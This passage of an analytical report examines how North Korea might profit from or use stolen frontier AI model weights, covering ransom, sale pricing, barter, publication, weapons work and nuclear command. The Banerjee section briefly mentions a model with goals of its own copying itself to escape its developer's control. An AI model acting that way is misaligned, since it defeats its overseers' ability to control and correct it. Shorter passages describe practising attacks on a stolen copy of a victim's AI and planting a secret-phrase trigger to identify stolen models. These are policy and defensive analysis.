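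Segal's point about the victim's AI also suggests a use for stolen weights that would be hard to match with a free model. If an exchange relied on the same model that North Korea had stolen, the hackers could practise misleading an exact copy for as long as they liked, and the developer would see none of the failed attempts. They could also study the model's internal workings, which makes it easier to find inputs that mislead it. There is no public sign that anyone has done this to a stolen model. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE didn't need to, because changing the assistant's settings was enough. The practice copy would also become much less useful when the exchange moved to a newer model, although companies don't always update as soon as they can.

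## Selling, trading or ransoming the weights

North Korea could also profit from stolen weights without running the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so it could sell the weights and still keep them. No sale of a frontier closed model's weights is publicly known, so the prices below are based on assumptions, checked against what criminals have asked for other companies' stolen code.

| Use of the weights | Accelerators North Korea would need |
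|---|---|
| Ransom | None |
| Publication | None |
| Sale or barter | None to hand over the file, but probably a server to demonstrate the model |
| Paid service | About two servers for every 40 agents |

Ransom and publication need only a disk and an internet connection, so North Korea's shortage of chips would not get in the way.

### Banerjee's list of motives

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty essay, lists reasons someone might steal a frontier model. A thief could strip out the safeguards and misuse the model, sell it to another state, or use it before its release. An activist might publish it on principle, and a model with goals of its own might copy itself to escape its developer's control. The essay mostly rejects two other motives. A public service running the stolen model would probably lose money, and the weights would reveal little about how the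 developer does research beyond the architecture.

According to Banerjee, early access matters most if the model speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could then use it to catch up. North Korea has too few chips to do that, but some possible buyers have plenty. The weights may therefore be more useful to a buyer than to North Korea, which is the best economic argument for a sale. The list leaves out ransom, although North Korean IT workers already demand ransoms for other stolen files.

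### Who might buy

A Chinese AI company would have the chips and engineers to make full use of the weights. It could use the model to write code and plan experiments, or to produce training text for its own models. When a rival distils a model through the paid service, the developer can ban the rival's accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but neither defence would work against a company that had the weights.

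But Chinese companies have good alternatives. Moonshot's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026, and its unreleased models may be closer. Distillation through ordinary accounts may also be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's software that let researchers move reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while working on a problem, from one model to another. A Chinese company might pay more for the developer's training code and research notes than for the weights, because those would also help it build its next model.

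A Chinese intelligence or military agency would want the model for hacking and analysis and would worry less about American lawsuits. It could also steal the model itself, since its hackers are probably at least as good as North Korea's. If North Korea ran the model on servers in China, the agency might be able to copy it from them for free. It might still buy the model to save time or to let North Korea take the blame for the theft.

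Russian agencies have more reason to buy, because Russia's models are weaker than China's. But they can download the Chinese models, and Russia's dependence on imported chips would limit how many copies of a stolen model they could run.

Of the other sanctioned states, Iran is the most plausible customer. It has active state hackers and has bought North Korean missiles. A state can want stolen weights as a better hacking tool without planning to train a frontier model. Banerjee's assumption that only countries racing to build AI with human-level general abilities would buy them, which would rule Iran out, therefore seems too narrow.

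Most criminals would be poor customers because they can get the same models cheaply. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article, reports that Google's researchers found dark-web markets selling access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions can cost $200 a month, so the largest discount would cut that to $6. Some sellers promise new login details if the developer bans the account. Other criminals pay nothing. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

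These accounts have the developer's safeguards, but a criminal who wants a model that rarely refuses can download an open-weight one. The stolen model might still appeal to a gang that needs new exploits for well-defended software, or to a dealer who already sells access to AI and could rent it out.

### What they might pay

A buyer should pay no more than it would cost to get the same benefit another way, minus the expected loss from being caught:

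Highest price = cost of the best alternative − (chance of exposure × loss if exposed)

A buyer who instead waits for an equally good free model loses the benefit of having the weights in the meantime. Suppose a four-month lead is worth $10 million a month to a Russian agency at first, and that monthly value falls steadily to zero. The average is $5 million a month, so waiting costs $20 million. The table uses a fifth of that amount for a smaller sanctioned state. That ratio and the other figures are assumptions.

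| Buyer | Best alternative | Cost of the alternative | Expected loss from exposure | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI company | More training and distillation | $100 million | 5% of $1 billion = $50 million | $50 million |
| Chinese state agency | Its own theft | $20 million | 10% of $50 million = $5 million | $15 million |
| Russian state agency | Waiting for a free model | $20 million | 10% of $20 million = $2 million | $18 million |
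| Smaller sanctioned state | Waiting for a free model | $4 million | 10% of $10 million = $1 million | $3 million |
| Ordinary criminal group | Discounted accounts | About $5,000 | Not needed | Below zero |

The criminal group's figure is below zero because of the cost of hardware. Over four months, 200 accounts at $6 a month each would cost $4,800, while renting two servers to run the stolen model would cost about $140,000. The group would lose money even if North Korea gave it the weights. States and AI companies would need similar machines to run an open-weight model instead, so the hardware cost makes little difference to what the stolen weights are worth to them.

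The Chinese company's figure is the least certain. The $1 billion loss covers US sanctions and losing foreign customers and access to American chips. If the chance of exposure were 10% instead of 5%, the company should pay nothing. The Russian figure depends more on the capability lag. With a seven-month lag, the lead would be larger and last longer, and the highest price would rise from $18 million to about $59 million.

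Banerjee suggests that some countries might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but gives no calculation and doubts they have much financial value when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A price that high would make more sense if the model were unreleased and greatly sped up AI research, or if developers stopped publishing open-weight models.

North Korea can make more by stealing cryptocurrency than by selling the weights. The crypto exchange Bitget initially estimated that it lost $351.6 million in a heist linked to North Korean cybercriminals (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*). That is about four times what all the buyers in the table would pay together.

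### What criminals have asked for stolen code

Two thefts in May 2026 give some idea of prices on the criminal market. A group called TeamPCP stole about 450 code repositories from the French AI company Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the repositories held about 5 gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning and delivering models, and that the group wanted about $25,000. TeamPCP also stole about 3,800 repositories from GitHub, the code-hosting company, and asked for $50,000. According to BestHub's *GitHub Breach Aftermath*, TeamPCP then passed the files to another group, and the price rose to $95,000.

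These are asking prices, and neither theft is known to have included a frontier model's weights. Mistral also publishes many of its models, so its code may be less valuable than a more secretive company's. Even so, a seller offered an AI developer's internal code for less than the price of one good accelerator, which suggests that criminal forums are a bad place to find a buyer with millions to spend. North Korea would do better to approach a state agency or company privately.

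North Korea already has people who could sell the weights. Help Net Security's *North Korean IT workers are extorting employers, FBI warns* quotes earlier official guidance that the country's IT workers abroad may help sell data stolen by its hackers. 38 North adds that North Korean operators buy stolen passwords on dark-web markets, so they know how those markets work.

### Why the seller would get less than the highest price

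A careful buyer would want proof that the model was genuine. Letting the buyer chat with it would prove little, because the seller could secretly pass each question to the developer's paid service. The sellers of GitHub's code published a list of files and some samples, but samples of weights are just numbers, and the buyer would have nothing to compare them with. A list of the model's layers and their sizes would be more convincing, but it would reveal the architecture.

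The most practical test would be to run the model on a machine with no internet connection and let the buyer ask it questions. The buyer could then compare the answers with those from a paid account. North Korea would have to control the machine throughout, because anyone who could open it might copy the weights. One server with a lot of ordinary memory might be enough, although the model would run slowly.

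Reselling the weights is harder because the first buyer can sell the same file for less. The buyer also can't be sure that North Korea won't sell more copies, so it has little reason to pay extra for exclusivity. TeamPCP promised to sell Mistral's code to only one buyer, according to PixelMind AI's *TeamPCP Hackers Put 450 Mistral AI Repos and 5GB of Source Code*. In September, somebody advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company denied any new intrusion, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code looked much like the files from May. Most likely, somebody was reselling the May files.

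North Korea could limit the damage from resale by selling to several buyers at once. It could also sell to intelligence agencies, which would usually rather keep the model than trade it. It would have to act quickly, because the weights lose value each time someone releases a better free model. If the Russian agency in the example spent three of the four months negotiating, the remaining lead would be worth only $1.25 million.

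Stolen code becomes outdated too. CrowdSec (2026), a security company that also had code stolen in May, wrote four months later that most of that code had since changed significantly. CrowdSec has an interest in playing down the theft, but it reasonably points out that its product depends on a large network of users, which a thief doesn't get with the code.

A sale would also put North Korea's own use of the model at risk. Each buyer might attack the same software, prompting its makers to fix flaws that North Korea was still using. A careless buyer could reveal the theft, and Banerjee notes that developers would then tighten security, possibly leaving the thief with only one chance. Excluding the $6.3 billion Binance theft, North Korean hackers have stolen a little over $1 billion a year in cryptocurrency since 2021, so an $18 million sale equals about 5% of what they steal in four months.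 If secret use of the model would increase thefts by more than that, North Korea would gain more by keeping the weights to itself, at least until the lead has shrunk.

Ordinary sellers also risk arrest. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in August on suspicion of being leading members of TeamPCP. The risk of arrest is much lower for hackers in Pyongyang, but not for middlemen abroad.

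### Renting out the stolen model

North Korea could also keep the weights and sell access to the running model. Banerjee argues that this would be unprofitable, because a thief has fewer chips than the developer and can't spread its costs over as many customers.

Selling access to a stolen model would probably earn North Korea little. Two rented H100 servers cost about $1,150 a day and might write 70 million tokens a day with a trillion-parameter model, or about $16 per million tokens. If North Korea sold all of them at an assumed official price of $25 per million, it would make about $600 a day after paying for the servers, or about $220,000 a year. The fake video calls brought in more than that every eight hours. North Korea would also have to compete with stolen accounts. A 97% discount on the same official price would leave 75 cents per million tokens, far below the $16 cost of running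 the servers.

Banerjee makes an exception for a thief who steals an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale. Even then, Banerjee expects the developer to win the customers back by releasing its best model, unless corporate bureaucracy delays the release. Safety concerns could delay it for longer. A developer that was holding back a model because of its hacking abilities could hardly release it just to compete with a criminal service, so the thief would be the only seller for some months.

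The argument is also weaker if the thief doesn't pay for its computers. IT之家 reports that some criminal and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models there. North Korea could serve customers from such servers until the owners noticed, but investigators might find the weights. Some customers might also pay more than the official price for a frontier model that refused no requests and kept no records for its developer. They would have to trust North Korea with their questions, and a hacker's questions might include the names of future victims.

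A developer could also easily identify a service that ran its stolen model. Banerjee suggests that the developer could train the model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If it suspected a service, it could open an account and type the phrase. North Korea could try to remove the reaction by fine-tuning, but it wouldn't know what to look for.

### Barter for chips, oil or military technology

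North Korea has plenty of stolen cryptocurrency but has trouble spending it on the things it needs most. Bartering the weights for those things would avoid the exchanges and banks that freeze its money. It would also let the two sides trade in stages, with North Korea handing over the last part of the file, or the key to decrypt it, after the final delivery.

North Korea would most naturally trade the weights for chips. The $15 million that a Chinese state agency might pay would buy 500 accelerators at $30,000 each, enough to run more than a thousand agents in North Korea. The agency could take them from its own stock, so North Korea wouldn't have to find hundreds of chips on the black market. But the agency would probably offer far fewer than 500, because chips are scarce and it might soon be able to get a comparable model for free.

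Oil would be easier for Russia to supply. At an assumed $90 a barrel, $18 million would buy 200,000 barrels of refined fuel, or 40% of the 500,000 barrels that the UN allows North Korea to import each year. Military technology has no market price. North Korea already sends Russia weapons, which are probably more useful to Moscow than a few months' lead in AI. It would more likely add the weights to a larger deal than trade them alone for missile or submarine technology.

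There is no public evidence that North Korea has traded stolen data for goods. The closest evidence is in SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026), which describes research by the security company DTEX. DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments through Korea Ryonbong General Corporation, a sanctioned defence company, between December 2025 and February 2026, and found that IT workers' earnings help pay for weapons that North Korea supplies to Russia. The organisations that handle the workers' money therefore already deal with the arms trade, but this isn't evidence that Russia has bought any stolen files.

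### Ransom from the developer

The developer might pay more than any buyer, because it has the most to lose. North Korea could also prove the theft to the developer much more easily than to a buyer. It could send a few thousand of the stolen weights, and the developer could check them against its own copy.

North Korean IT workers have made this kind of demand many times. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned that, after companies discovered them, workers had held stolen data and code for ransom, and some had published code. Scoop reported in April 2025 that extortion had increased since October 2024, that dismissed workers had threatened to give source code to competitors, and that larger organisations had become targets.

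The best-documented group is the 14 North Koreans whom a US grand jury indicted in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* alleges that they earned at least $88 million over about six years, partly by threatening to leak employers' information. When one employer refused to pay, a worker published its information, causing hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage. News Wire's *North Korean worker used fake ID to get remote IT job* (2026) describes a later case in New Zealand, where a large company discovered a North Korean contractor, dismissed the worker and refused to pay for the work. The worker then threatened to release sensitive information.

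These cases show that North Koreans make such threats and sometimes carry them out. They are weaker evidence of how the state would handle a frontier model, because most seem to involve dismissed workers trying to get a last payment. Much more senior people would decide whether to demand tens of millions of dollars from a leading AI company.

The main problem with paying a ransom is that the developer can't check whether North Korea has deleted every copy. Suppose publication would cost the developer $500 million in lost sales. If paying reduced the chance of publication by 20 percentage points, it would be worth at most $100 million to the developer. If it reduced the chance by only 5 points, it would be worth at most $25 million. North Korea could also demand a second payment, and the developer might do better to spend the money on releasing its next model sooner.

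Paying a ransom could also be illegal. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments, says that paying these workers may break the law in many countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea. A large ransom would be harder to defend than wages paid by mistake. North Korea could pose as an ordinary criminal gang, but American sanctions can apply even when the victim doesn't know who it is paying. A frontier developer would almost certainly call the FBI before paying.

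A ransom demand would also alert the developer to the theft and end any secret use of the model. North Korea would therefore do best to use the weights for hacking first and demand a ransom later. By then, the developer would have newer models and less reason to pay. Threats against governments involve different stakes and are better considered alongside North Korea's other bargaining methods.

### Publishing the weights

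Publishing the weights would earn North Korea nothing directly, but it could do so to carry out a threat or to hurt an American company. The clearest precedent for a leak out of spite is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. Hackers published employees' emails and unreleased films around the release of a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un.

Uploading a terabyte of weights at 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, and copies would then spread through file-sharing networks beyond anyone's control. Other companies could run the model on their own servers, and customers in countries where American courts have little power might stop paying the developer.

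Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights because revealing the theft would harm their relations with other countries. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so it has less to lose than most states, although it still depends on China and Russia. A stronger reason not to publish is that doing so would destroy the weights' remaining value for hacking and sale, and let defenders use the same model to search for flaws.

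North Korea would find it hard to use the threat of publication well. While the model is better than any freely available model, publishing it would hurt the developer badly, but North Korea would also lose something valuable, so the developer might think it was bluffing. A year later, North Korea would lose almost nothing by publishing, but the developer would have much less to fear.

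## Using the model for weapons work

North Korea tested nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles years before anyone had a capable language model. A stolen model would help only where a shortage of knowledge, code or trained staff slows the work. There appears to be no public evidence that North Korea has used a frontier model to design weapons, so the table below is inference. The last column compares the stolen model with the best free one.

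| Field | What mostly limits progress | Where a frontier model could help | Gain over a free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and guidance | Sensors, chips, battlefield data | Writing software, labelling images | Small |
| Missiles | Flight tests, parts, factories | Engineering code, analysing tests | Small |
| Nuclear warheads | Fissile material, test data | Simulation code, plant maintenance | Very small |
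| Chemical and biological agents | Probably laboratory skill and production | Explaining published research | Uncertain |
| Planning and command | Surveillance and communications | Translation, staff work, war games | Small |

### The AI that North Korea has shown in its weapons

On 26 May 2026 North Korea tested a small cruise missile that state media described as AI-guided. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026), it is fired from a truck with 22 launch tubes and has a reported range of 100 kilometres. It probably navigates by measuring its own motion and comparing the ground below with a stored map, a method that is decades old and doesn't need AI. State media claimed AI guidance only for the final approach to the target.

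Two South Korean analysts quoted in Jack Kim's *North Korea tests AI-guided missiles and artillery rockets designed for modern warfare* (2026) thought the AI recognises the target. One of them, Hong Min, said the report gave no way to judge how sophisticated it was. NK Insider's *Tactical weapons test signals more complex threats on the Korean peninsula* reaches a similar view and adds that nobody outside North Korea knows whether the guidance works under jamming. Analysts told Jack Kim that this seemed to be North Korea's first public mention of AI in a missile. But Kim Jong Un had claimed in February that a 600-millimetre rocket launcher used AI, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026).

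North Korea has made similar claims about its drones for longer. Kim ordered mass production of suicide drones in November 2024, and Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft* describes a test of AI-equipped versions in March 2025. In October 2026 he visited what South Korea's Unification Ministry called the North's first drone-only exhibition (ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026)). AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reports that the display included racks of small, cheap attack drones and mock-ups of South Korean howitzers and American-type tanks as targets.

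Nearly all of this comes from state media. A photograph of a drone exploding against a vehicle is good evidence that the drone flies, but it can't show whether software or a remote operator steered the drone.

### Why a frontier model would stay on the ground

A program that can tell a tank from a lorry can be very small. The smallest recent versions of YOLO, an object-detection network that appears in North Korean journals, have about three million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they take up six megabytes and run on a phone chip. The trillion-parameter model used as a stand-in for a stolen one has more than 300,000 times as many parameters and needs two servers that draw about 20 kilowatts.

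A large model would also be too slow. A cruise missile flying at an assumed 250 metres a second covers its last kilometre in four seconds. A model writing 20 tokens a second would produce about 80 in that time. Engineers could leave the model on the ground and send its instructions by radio, but an enemy could jam the link. Avoiding jamming is one of the main reasons to put recognition software in a weapon.

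The frontier model could still help during design by writing and debugging the small program's code, building simulated scenes and labelling training images. It could process 100,000 frames of drone video in about two hours, assuming 1,500 tokens a frame and the earlier rate of 20,000 tokens a second for two H100 servers. But a hundred soldiers could label the same frames in a day at 1,000 each, and free models can label images too. Fine-tuning a foreign civilian model, such as one that recognises objects from the air, is even easier, and Hyuk Kim warned about this in 2024.

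The pictures are harder to get than the software, and stolen weights would not include infrared footage of South Korean vehicles. Vu expects North Korea to use battlefield data from Ukraine, but only as much as Russia chooses to share. That war has mostly been fought on land, so the data would help the army much more than the navy or air force. Programs trained on it would also be suited to trenches and long standoffs, while a Korean war could quickly reach Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border.

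To use a weapon, North Korea must also find its target. The Institute for the Study of War judges in its *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* that North Korea probably lacks the complex targeting systems that precision strikes require. These include satellites, aircraft and communications that can find a moving target and pass on its position before it leaves. A language model could help North Korean analysts interpret images, but they would still have few to work with.

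### Missiles

North Korea's missiles have improved through use in war, which produces measurements that North Korea could not get from a textbook or a model. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian technical upgrades made them more accurate and reduced failures in flight. Its later update (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) cites a Japanese news report that Russian feedback and combat experience had made them significantly more accurate. The news report relies on one unnamed Ukrainian intelligence official, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian help, but the claim is plausible.

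Solving the missile programme's hardest remaining problems also requires tests. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) notes that a June 2024 test of a missile carrying several warheads, each able to hit a different target, apparently failed. North Korea has since tested a more powerful solid-fuel motor that might help. A model could search the flight data for the cause of a failure and suggest changes, but engineers would have to build and launch another missile to find out whether the changes worked.

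Production is a separate limit. Kim Jong Un wants to increase the country's capacity to build ballistic and cruise missiles by 2.5 times over five years, which will take machine tools, propellant and trained workers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency says North Korea still illegally buys missile parts it can't make at home, often with the help of Chinese and Russian nationals (The Morung Express' *North Korea in 'strongest strategic position' in decades*).

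One can reasonably argue that a stolen model would speed up weapons work. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) writes that AI has the potential to aid weapons design, and a frontier model can do much of an engineer's programming and calculation. Suppose a new missile takes five years to develop and desk work accounts for 30% of that time. A free model that cut the desk work by 40% would save about seven months, while a stolen model that cut it by 50% would save nine.

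The difference is less than two months, even if the stolen model stays ahead for all five years. If its lead lasted four to seven months, the extra saving would be less than a week. These percentages are assumptions, and a model that solved a problem North Korean engineers couldn't solve would be worth more than the hours it saved. But a short lead is still much less useful for a weapons programme that takes years than for a theft that takes weeks.

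### Nuclear warheads and fissile material

The Congressional Research Service writes that the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) largely determines the number and type of warheads a country can build. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un visited a new enrichment plant, probably at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. 38 North cites one expert's estimate that the plant has about 4,600 centrifuges and another's that it could make 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least four to eight weapons.

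If a model's maintenance advice raised the plant's output by 5%, North Korea would gain 5 to 10 kilograms a year, less than half of what one weapon needs. A second plant of the same size would add 20 times as much.

Material may not be the only limit. Some outside experts think North Korea has produced enough material for up to 90 warheads but has assembled only about 50. It could be holding material in reserve, waiting for missiles to carry the warheads, or having trouble with design or assembly. Technical advice would make much difference only if the trouble is with design or assembly. Even then, North Korea's scientists have built and tested six devices, and they know far more about their own designs than a commercial model could have learned from public text.

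A stolen model could write better code for simulating nuclear weapons, but it couldn't supply the test measurements needed to check the results. The established nuclear powers rely on simulation instead of testing, and American scientists can check theirs against the records of more than a thousand tests. North Korea has held six, the last of them in 2017. Its designers would probably learn more from a seventh test than from a stolen model, and the Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that North Korea was ready to hold one whenever it chose.

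North Korean nuclear scientists also use older kinds of AI. Hyuk Kim describes a study in which researchers at Kim Il Sung University used a genetic algorithm to arrange the fuel in a power reactor. This method repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions so far, and it doesn't need a language model or much hardware. The study was civilian, but Hyuk Kim thought the researchers were worth watching because they also study how fuel changes as it burns, which is relevant to plutonium.

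Russia could offer more than a model could. In April 2025 the commander of US forces in Korea said that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile-related technology, expertise and materials with North Korea. The public record doesn't show how much of this concerns warheads, and NK Insider found no conclusive public evidence that the weapons tested in May 2026 used technology transferred from Russia. That Russian help matters more than a model's advice is therefore well supported for missile accuracy but mostly inferred for nuclear weapons.

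A stolen model might contribute most to weapons work through espionage. The U.S. Intelligence Community says North Korean hackers spy to fill gaps in the country's weapons programmes. The model could help them break into a foreign missile company, then translate and sort what they stole. Stolen test records would give North Korean engineers real experimental measurements. The model's advantage over free models would also be larger here, because defence companies protect their networks better than most victims do.

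### Chemical and biological agents

American officials say North Korea already has both kinds of weapons programme. The State Department (2025) found that it was violating the Biological Weapons Convention and said it was improving its abilities by working with foreign scientists and buying equipment abroad. The department describes a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and dates North Korea's biological weapons capabilities to at least the 1960s, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

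Other assessments are more cautious. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that North Korea "probably" had a biological warfare programme and "almost certainly" had a chemical one. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence told senators that the country had biological and chemical capabilities it could use in a war or a covert attack, according to Asia Business Daily.

The Stimson Center, an American research institute, found that public assessments of North Korea's biological weapons programme have been inconsistent. The State Department once accused the country of having a mature offensive programme, then for nearly a decade described only its research infrastructure, and later returned to accusations from 20 years earlier. Outsiders therefore have little idea how capable the programme is. The evidence on chemical weapons is stronger. In 2017 attackers killed Kim Jong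 Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport, and the US government held North Korea responsible.

Evidence on how much AI helps is mixed, and most of it concerns novices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models did help.

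In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about biological threats. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. A trial published in February 2026 gave 153 beginners a series of biology laboratory tasks. About 5% of those who could use AI models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

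Results from written tests are more worrying. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on difficult questions about laboratory problems in virology, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own fields. Together, the studies suggest that a model can answer difficult laboratory questions well without making an untrained person competent in a laboratory. The studies all used models that are now well out of date, so a current one might help more.

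A state programme would probably need this kind of help less than a lone beginner would, because it can train scientists for years, give them laboratories and let them learn from failures. A frontier model might still save experts time or suggest something they had missed, but no public study measures its value to an established weapons programme. Free models provide some of the same help. In SaferAI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks. A stolen model that its developer had trained further for approved biologists could be more useful, though nobody outside the developer can say how much more.

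North Korea might do more harm by selling or publishing the weights than by using them in its own laboratories. The model could then reach groups that have some money and equipment but few experts, and these groups probably have more to gain from its advice than North Korea does. They would still need servers to run the model and practical skill to apply its advice.

### Military planning

At its congress in February 2026, the ruling party adopted a plan to modernise every branch of the armed forces with AI, according to Vu. North Korea's published research in this area is basic. Hyuk Kim describes a 2022 North Korean study that applied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest score, to a war game. The researchers rewarded the program for winning, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. Kim inferred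 that they were modelling small artillery battles and called the simulations embryonic.

A frontier model could build richer simulations, play the opposing commander, translate or summarise captured documents, and tutor officers and engineers. A copy running 40 agents could serve a headquarters or a large class. A private copy would also keep military secrets away from foreign companies. A free model on the same servers would do most of this nearly as well.

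Even with better software, commanders would still need to find out where enemy forces are, and Vu notes that North Korea has few ways to watch them. Officers would also have reason to distrust an American model, since its developer could have trained it to change its behavior in response to a secret phrase.

### AI in nuclear command

Vu worries that North Korea might let AI launch nuclear weapons if it lost contact with the leadership. This could deter an attempt to kill Kim Jong Un, since his death would not prevent retaliation. But the software might mistake a broken communications link for an attack on the leadership, or a harmless object in the sky for an incoming missile. Even a low error rate would be dangerous. If a system checked for an attack once a day and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 31%.

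North Korean law already allows for Kim being unable to give orders. A 2013 law reserved the final decision on using nuclear weapons to the supreme commander, but a 2022 law covers attacks that endanger the nuclear command system. The constitution that South Korea released in May 2026 lets the head of state delegate authority over nuclear weapons to a command body. The Institute for the Study of War considers this arrangement more decentralised and warns that it could make nuclear use more likely, especially as North Korea places nuclear-capable weapons with artillery units near the border. 38 North thinks the new wording almost certainly changed nothing in practice, because a leader who commands the weapons could always delegate.

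None of these sources shows that North Korea has put AI in its nuclear command, though Barnhart, writing in 38 North, expects it to experiment with AI-based command for its strategic forces.

North Korea would not need a stolen model to build the system that Vu fears. The Soviet Union had a partly automatic one, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. It combined sensors and communications checks with a small crew who could order a launch if the leadership was dead. A modern version could use simple rules and small recognition programs. A frontier model would be a poor replacement because it is harder to test and would depend on a few servers that an enemy could destroy.

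A stolen model could add to the danger less directly if officials asked it to interpret warnings during a crisis. It might make fewer mistakes than a free model, but officials might also trust it more and check its answers less. Vu wants any future arms control agreement with North Korea to specify how the country will keep AI from having sole authority to launch. That rule would be just as necessary if North Korea used a small program it had written itself.

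## Prestige, bargaining with governments and control at home

Only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build a frontier model. A government that appeared to have one could present itself as a technological power and tell its people that sanctions had failed. But it would have to let others know about the model, which would make its hacking less effective.

### What Kim Jong Un has said about AI

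Kim talks about AI mainly as a part of weapons. *Not just nukes*, an October 2025 article in Korea Daily, quotes him as wanting unmanned equipment and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces. Opening an arms exhibition that month, he promised to make them central to that effort, and according to the article he linked this to "great-power status". The article quotes only that phrase, so it is unclear how directly he made the connection.

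Kim's statements in 2026 are similar. *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026) describes his September tour of munitions plants. In October he called for "absolute superiority" in drones at a public exhibition (Reddy, *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones*, 2026). The party paper Rodong Sinmun took a broader view on 5 June, calling advanced technology a "key driver of national development" and stressing the importance of AI, according to NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else*.

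None of these statements mentions a large language model. The best evidence that North Korea wants its own is a South Korean intelligence official's remark about signs of work on a domestic generative AI. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* quoted the remark in 2024.

While visiting nuclear facilities in November 2026, Kim also denied seeking "recognition" from other countries, according to *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (Zwirko, 2026). His denial is hard to take literally, because he has made American respect for his country's nuclear status a condition for better relations. But it does suggest that nuclear weapons matter far more to his idea of status than AI does.

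### What the party congress planned

According to Vu, the February 2026 party congress set out an AI plan for every service of the armed forces. North Korea's published summary is much less specific. *Democratic People's Republic of Korea Special Issue* (2026), an account of the congress from the state magazine Pictorial Korea, lists "various AI unmanned attack systems" among the planned weapons.

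The detailed plan may come from an earlier Daily NK report, which names the same five services as Vu. The August 2025 report cited an unnamed military source who said the General Staff had ordered the army, navy, air force, special operations forces and Strategic Force to draft AI plans before the congress. The army was to plan AI command systems for its infantry and artillery, and the special forces were to plan drone assassinations and infiltration. The Strategic Force, which operates nuclear missiles, was to work on AI-based systems for storing and commanding nuclear weapons. The services had less than two months to report, and the source said officers felt under pressure. Officers under such pressure have good reason to exaggerate how much AI they use.

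The congress may have approved such a plan without announcing it. 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress* (2026) notes that state media published only a summary of Kim's report, which says that enemies "can't and shouldn't know" what the country is planning. Kim seems to like showing off finished weapons while keeping the plans behind them secret.

### Admitting the theft or claiming an invention

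North Korea could boast about a stolen model in two ways.

| | Admitting the theft | Presenting the model as North Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Our hackers beat a leading American company | Our engineers can build frontier AI |
| What outsiders could check | The developer could confirm it; everyone else would have to trust the developer | Very little from a video, a lot from using the model |
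| Cost in secrecy | The developer and police start investigating at once | Small at first, total once somebody identifies the model |

If North Korea admitted the theft, it could easily prove to the developer that it had the weights. It could publish a hash of the files, a short string of characters calculated from their contents, and the developer could compare it with a hash of its own files. Nobody could work out the weights from the hash. But the developer might refuse to comment, leaving the public with only North Korea's word.

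North Korea normally denies hacking, as it did after the attack on Sony Pictures. Admitting to this theft would also be awkward at home, because boasting about an American company's software would fit badly with Juche, the state ideology of self-reliance. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) notes that the revised constitution requires a more "Juche-oriented" defence industry.

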